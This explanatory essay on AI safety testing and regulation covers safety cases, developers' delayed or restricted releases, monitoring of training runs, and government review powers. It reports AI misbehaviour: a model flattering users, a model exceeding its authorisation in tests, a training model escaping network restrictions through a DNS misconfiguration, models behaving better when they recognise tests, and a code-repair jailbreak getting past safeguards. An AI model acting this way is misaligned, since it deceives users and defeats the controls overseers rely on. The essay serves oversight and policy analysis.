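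### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that safety-critical industries developed the method. The developer has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion that the system is safe, and critics can then challenge each step. An ordinary evaluation report can list a model's scores and leave readers to infer that it is safe.

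Suppose a developer expects 1,000 people to seriously attempt to misuse a model in a year. In tests, the model's refusals stop 99% of attempts, and monitoring catches 90% of the rest in time. The developer might conclude that one person will succeed:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1

This assumes that people who get past the refusals are no better than anyone else at avoiding the monitors. If they are more skilled and monitoring catches only half of them, five will succeed. This assumption could easily be missed in a list of test scores, but a good safety case would include it, with evidence.

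OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes AI models more complex in ways hard to predict. By November, OpenAI had made them part of its process.

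A safety case also needs a reviewer who can reject it. thezvi objects that a company can always convince itself that a release is safe if the release matters enough to it. Nuclear operators write safety cases too, but a regulator examines them and can refuse a licence.

### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model endorsed people's doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in a post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

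OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it had to weigh this vague complaint against favourable results. It relied on the results and released the version, which it later called the wrong decision.

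The favourable user trial was weak evidence against the testers' complaint. People often enjoy flattery, so users' approval was a poor measure of their interests. Their approval was also closely related to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had given weight to in a change to the model's training. OpenAI thought this change had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

The testers' unease alone may not have justified cancelling the update, but OpenAI could have followed it up with little effort by writing a few dozen prompts designed to elicit flattery. The company later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped, since flattery is not one of the risks it covers.

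### Claude Mythos Preview: restricted after its cyber results

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In its tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown security flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and to people who maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

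The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview. It reported that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had ever completed it. The result supports Anthropic's claim that this model was more dangerous than earlier ones, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

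Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required the restriction. The managers chose to impose it because of the test results, and they could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule.

The Next Web lists the restriction among several reversals by Anthropic in 2026, because the company later released the model. The restriction may still have been useful because it delayed the release. Its value depends on how many flaws the selected companies repaired in that time and whether Anthropic's safeguards had improved by the time of release.

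### GPT-6 Astra: released at the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI had concluded this the night before from a few days of tests and expert opinions. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored it for risky actions, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements.

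Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The tests of Astra only partly explain the delay, because OpenAI gave equal prominence to the July breach of Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

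On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It began releasing Astra two days later. The version for general use refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers received the full cyber abilities.

OpenAI did not follow its 2025 framework exactly. The framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, while some training of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reasonably argue that these controls were the safeguards the framework called for, but that would mean it wrote the standard after seeing the result, which researchers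 register clinical trials in advance to prevent.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company halted the release on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back models like this one when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

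The reason here was the model's behaviour, whereas with Astra OpenAI had worried mainly about what attackers could do with it. Restricting dangerous requests helps against attackers but does much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions during ordinary work. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a bad result of this kind is also more credible than a good one.

A week earlier, on 20 September, a model in training had exploited a misconfiguration in OpenAI's domain name system, which translates web addresses, to get past the company's network restrictions and gain limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The incident may have made the company more cautious about GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is hard to know whether the test results alone would have led to the same decision.

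### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers needed to slow down enough to build AI safely, though he still opposed stopping altogether. He also announced several delays at Anthropic, and test results played a different role in each.

| Decision | Reason Anthropic gave | Role of test results |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough | Direct: a safeguard fell short |
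| Limit the use of one model inside the company | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Partial: testing was still under way |
| Delay the initial training of the next model from November to January | Better alignment, and better protection against theft | None from that model, which did not exist yet |

News reports partly confused these decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to the release of a finished model. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which the six weeks refer to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Scripps News also distinguishes pretraining from release.

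Amodei said the company delayed training because it wanted to meet a higher standard, not because of a safety incident or a credible concern about one, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but not that it will stop because of a test result. The paused releases are better evidence that it will, because the company had a product to sell and found that a safeguard did not work well enough.

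Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. A developer with a three-month lead over its nearest rival would lose almost half of that lead. But nobody outside Anthropic can check how the classifiers performed or how close they came to the standard.

### Shortened testing and commercial pressure

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness at OpenAI, replied that automation had allowed the company to strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

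His answer is convincing for some tests, because a computer can run thousands of prompts overnight and more time would add little. But people need longer to find new ways of getting a dangerous ability out of a model, and an experiment like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial takes months. Researchers have compared drugs approved just before a deadline with other drugs, but nobody has made a similar comparison for AI models, so the effect of the shorter testing is unmeasured.

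California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company puts growth ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's delays that autumn count against the broadest version of them, although most came after the breach drew public attention.

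Anthropic is under similar pressure. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and now has to answer to shareholders. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But share prices move for many reasons, and delaying a model that customers have never seen costs less than withdrawing one they use.

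Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to discount its own results. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". In November the company brought in four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and gave each a defined task. METR's was to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

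Several researchers said this fell short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

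The criticism is important because problems known to employees have gone unreported before. At Merrell, a technician knew that the monkey data were false, and at Boeing, several employees knew about the slow simulator response. An evaluator who sees only the final data and speaks only to approved staff could easily miss problems like these.

### Models used inside the company before release

AI developers routinely use unreleased models to write code and build the next model, whereas drug companies cannot use an unapproved drug on their staff to speed up their research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a model the company called Model 2, which was stronger at many tasks than any it sold. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a release decision would not have covered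 this use.

Limiting a model to internal use prevents outside criminals from sending it requests. But employees may connect it to the company's code, messages and computer systems, where a model that exceeds its instructions could do a great deal of damage. The model could also introduce flaws into its successors. Internal use also speeds up development, which leaves less time to improve tests and safeguards. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

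Developers' frameworks partly cover internal use. OpenAI's applies to agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. At the High threshold for hacking, it requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use, but at the High threshold for biology, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, relies partly on the amount of computing power used to train a model.

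Written rules did not ensure that runs were monitored. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored only some of the training and other runs in which models used tools, concentrating on those it considered riskiest. After the breach, it required monitoring for every training run and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated investigators now examine suspicious actions, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

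By November OpenAI had divided development into three stages: research in closed-off environments, use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. In a risk report, Anthropic describes checks that include automatic monitoring of proposed code changes and of how staff use its coding tool. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

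A review before internal use can prevent some harm that a release decision would come too late to stop. Two weeks may be enough to repeat the automated tests and look for obvious misbehaviour, but probably not to find a rare fault that appears only after months of work on real systems. Employees' use of the model could reveal such a fault, much as monitoring after approval reveals rare side effects of drugs, but by then they may already have used the model to help build the next one.

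## What governments can do with AI test results

As of December 2026, officials in several countries can see test results for frontier models before release, but few can block a release because of a bad result. American and British evaluators depend on developers agreeing to give them access. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model, though the company doesn't need permission to launch it. The US states with laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish their findings.

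### American evaluators and their agreements

The main civilian evaluator in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

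The figure of 40 shows how much testing CAISI does, but not whether any result changed a release. The agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can ignore the findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the tests.

CAISI is also politically vulnerable. It has no permanent legal standing, and one director, Collin Burns, held the job for four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Washington Post had reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

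### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary review that covers only hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners" that officials help choose, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

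The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials who find a dangerous ability in a model can warn the developer and strengthen the government's defences, but the order gives them no power to stop its release.

Thirty days is long enough for automated hacking tests, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of AI assistance in biology took eight weeks. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could also miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

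The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework, but it did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the contents, citing unnamed sources. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This makes the tested model more likely to be the one people will use, but leaves less time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

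The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the tests secret is reasonable because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well on them. But that risk doesn't justify hiding how the review works or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The paper suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the tests, and that the government should publish its criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they would not be fully independent, because they work under contract to the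 Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company going back on such commitments could endanger the public.

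### Two interrupted releases in June 2026

The US government interrupted two releases in June, one with a binding order and the other with a request.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, which has the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5 but with added safeguards against uses such as hacking. Three days after the release, the government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer.

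The authority came from export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm calls the directive the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

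Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it was right that officials should ask what a model adds to those already available.

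Anthropic also argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw it. Suppose 20 independent teams attack a model, and each has a 20% chance of finding a narrow jailbreak. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 99%

Nearly every model would fail, so the test would hardly distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, is a better criterion. If each team had a 1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 18%.

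By contrast, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and gave the government their details. The company said it did this at the government's request and expected a wider release within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, calls this a directive and cites a report that the administration would approve customers one by one. "Request" seems more accurate, because OpenAI used that word and the executive order gave officials no power to require it. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its newest product, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

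Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI added that this level of government control should not become permanent.

The two cases show that the government can keep a model off the market without an approval law. But export controls are a poor tool for this, because they restrict access by nationality, and an American criminal could misuse the same model. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If developers expect that officials may suspend a model without a clear standard, they will have less reason to cooperate with voluntary tests.

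### Britain's access to American models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on voluntary access. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report (described in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Both companies released new models on 22 September.

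The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed it when Kelly wrote. It also described a delay in AISI's access, not a permanent ban. But even a short delay could prevent AISI from finding a problem before release, when it is easiest to fix.

The United States would also lose something. If American and British evaluators each find 70% of serious flaws, and their misses are unrelated, together they find 91%. In practice, they probably tend to miss the same flaws, so the benefit would be smaller.

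### Rules in the European Union, the states and Australia

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this category. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, then reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time of release.

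The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer doesn't need approval before releasing the model, so the system resembles American car regulation more than drug regulation. The Commission has to find the problem, possibly after millions of people have started using the model.

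California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarize their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. The Act prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, a small amount for a company worth hundreds of billions.

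New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

In September 2024, Australia's government proposed mandatory testing for general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

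| | Who outside the company sees results before release | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Advise, ask for a delay, or use powers meant for other purposes, such as export controls |
| United Kingdom | AISI, if the developer agrees | Advise and publish findings |
| European Union | The AI Office, under the code of practice | Order changes, restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer |
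| California | Nobody, unless the developer chooses; the public sees a summary at release | Fine a developer that breaks the disclosure rules |

### Proposals for an approval regime

Under approval regulation, a developer would have to wait for a regulator's decision before releasing a model. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed a version of this, based on the FDA, in *Safe Before Sale* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. At several "approval gates", developers would have to show that their models were safe, and regulators would be able to examine the evidence directly. Mandatory industry fees would help keep the regulator and outside evaluators independent of any one developer. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors supports paying testers this way, but a regulator funded by fees could still become too accommodating to the industry as a whole.

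*Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its abilities will grow, and agrees safety and security measures. The regulator then authorises training.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
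3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the developer may release it and which safeguards must continue.

This would protect against theft and harm during development as well as after release, and it would set the tests before anyone knows the results. But according to the proposal, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them. It therefore calls for agencies and developers to improve their evaluations before an approval regime begins.

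Amodei called for a similar regime in June 2026. He wrote that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high safety standards (Turan, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, 2026). His proposal covered hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions (InfoCom, *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου*, 2026).

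On 30 November, Amodei proposed rules that would also cover models before release. According to InfoCom, developers would assess the risks of training and internal use, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. The government could block training or release if a model's abilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not kept pace.

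He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic, where he is chief executive, plans to wait only 14 days, so it is not testing the rule he recommends.

Amodei has a commercial interest in these rules, because an established company can meet them more easily than a new one. But the rules would also constrain Anthropic. On the day the government suspended Anthropic's models, the company restated its support for a legal power to block unsafe releases. It asked for a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

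### Whether AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works best when a regulator can identify the product, measure its risks, and observe how the company develops and tests it. In 2024, they doubted that frontier AI met these conditions well enough for a simple copy of the FDA to work.

The product is the hardest part to define. A regulator could approve one version of a model with specified tools and safeguards, and agree in advance on which changes the developer may make, as the FDA does for AI medical devices. This would cover the developer's own updates but not every business that builds an agent on top of the model.

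The regulator also needs a rule for which models to review. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start. But it measures danger crudely, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power. The NSA's hacking tests measure the danger more directly, but they can be run only after the model is built.

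A regulator could measure some risks better than others. Hacking is the easiest to measure, because evaluators can watch a model break into a computer, and models have broken into real companies' systems during tests. Biological risk is harder, as the wide range of plausible effects in Hong and colleagues' trial shows. Loss of control is harder still, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Carpenter and Ezell's objection about measurement has therefore become weaker for hacking but remains strong for biological risk and loss of control.

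AI development could be easier to observe than drug development in some ways. The largest training runs need huge data centres, and computers can record everything a model does. But the developer controls those records, and outsiders cannot easily see what happens to a model after it is stolen or another company modifies it. To observe AI development, a regulator would need the power to inspect records and speak freely to employees. The evaluators OpenAI brought in during November had only limited access to its staff.

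By these conditions, the case for approval regulation is strongest when it covers only the hacking abilities of the most capable models. A regulator that also had to certify models as safe from loss of control would probably have to reject nearly all of them or approve them on weak evidence.

### Delay, entry barriers and open models

Critics of approval regulation point to the cost of delay. The earlier rule for following up a warning applies here too. Suppose a one-month delay costs developers and users $500 million, there is a 1% chance that the model would cause a disaster, and the review has a 50% chance of preventing it. The review is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than:

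$500 million / (0.01 × 0.5) = $100 billion

A month's delay could therefore be justified for the kind of catastrophe that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers, but not for most ordinary faults. These numbers are only illustrative. If the chance of disaster were 10%, a review would be worthwhile for harms above $10 billion.

Long reviews are harder to defend. A review lasting the FDA's standard ten months would be longer than the lead one American developer usually has over another, which is a few months. Delay can also do harm by keeping a model from people who would use it to fix security flaws. Giving those people early access, which the June order allows, would reduce that harm.

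A legal deadline would limit the delay, but Congress would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Under the 1938 drug law, the application took effect automatically. The same default for AI would favour developers whenever the regulator was short of staff.

Requiring approval could also protect large companies from competition. A $10 million review would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 10% to one that took $100 million. A high threshold for review would exempt most small developers, although it might also exempt a cheap but dangerous model. Secret rules make the problem worse because newcomers cannot prepare for them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear the unpublished framework may quietly give some companies a head start.

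Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot recall every copy or stop users from removing its safeguards. Review before release would therefore be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, yet the August framework leaves open models out. One reason for caution about requiring review is that open models let independent researchers examine internals that the leading companies keep private. Another is that an American rule could not stop a foreign developer from publishing its own model. A reasonable compromise would be to require approval only for open models above a high threshold of ability, and to test those models without safeguards, since users can remove them.

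Trump has argued that strict rules would help China catch up. Amodei's answer is to block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he says would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. That extra room depends on the controls working, and they would not reduce competition between American companies.

Critics also have reason to worry that officials would use a veto for political ends. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge later called the decision "Orwellian". But officials can already block a model without an approval law, as the Fable suspension shows. Such a law could extend this power, but it could also limit it by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

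Congress had not created an approval regime by early December 2026. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’: Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for reining in advanced AI* reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely. Lawmakers were trying to add three bills that Amodei endorsed to a defence bill before the end of the year, but these dealt with exports of advanced technology, and none would require a developer to test a model before release.
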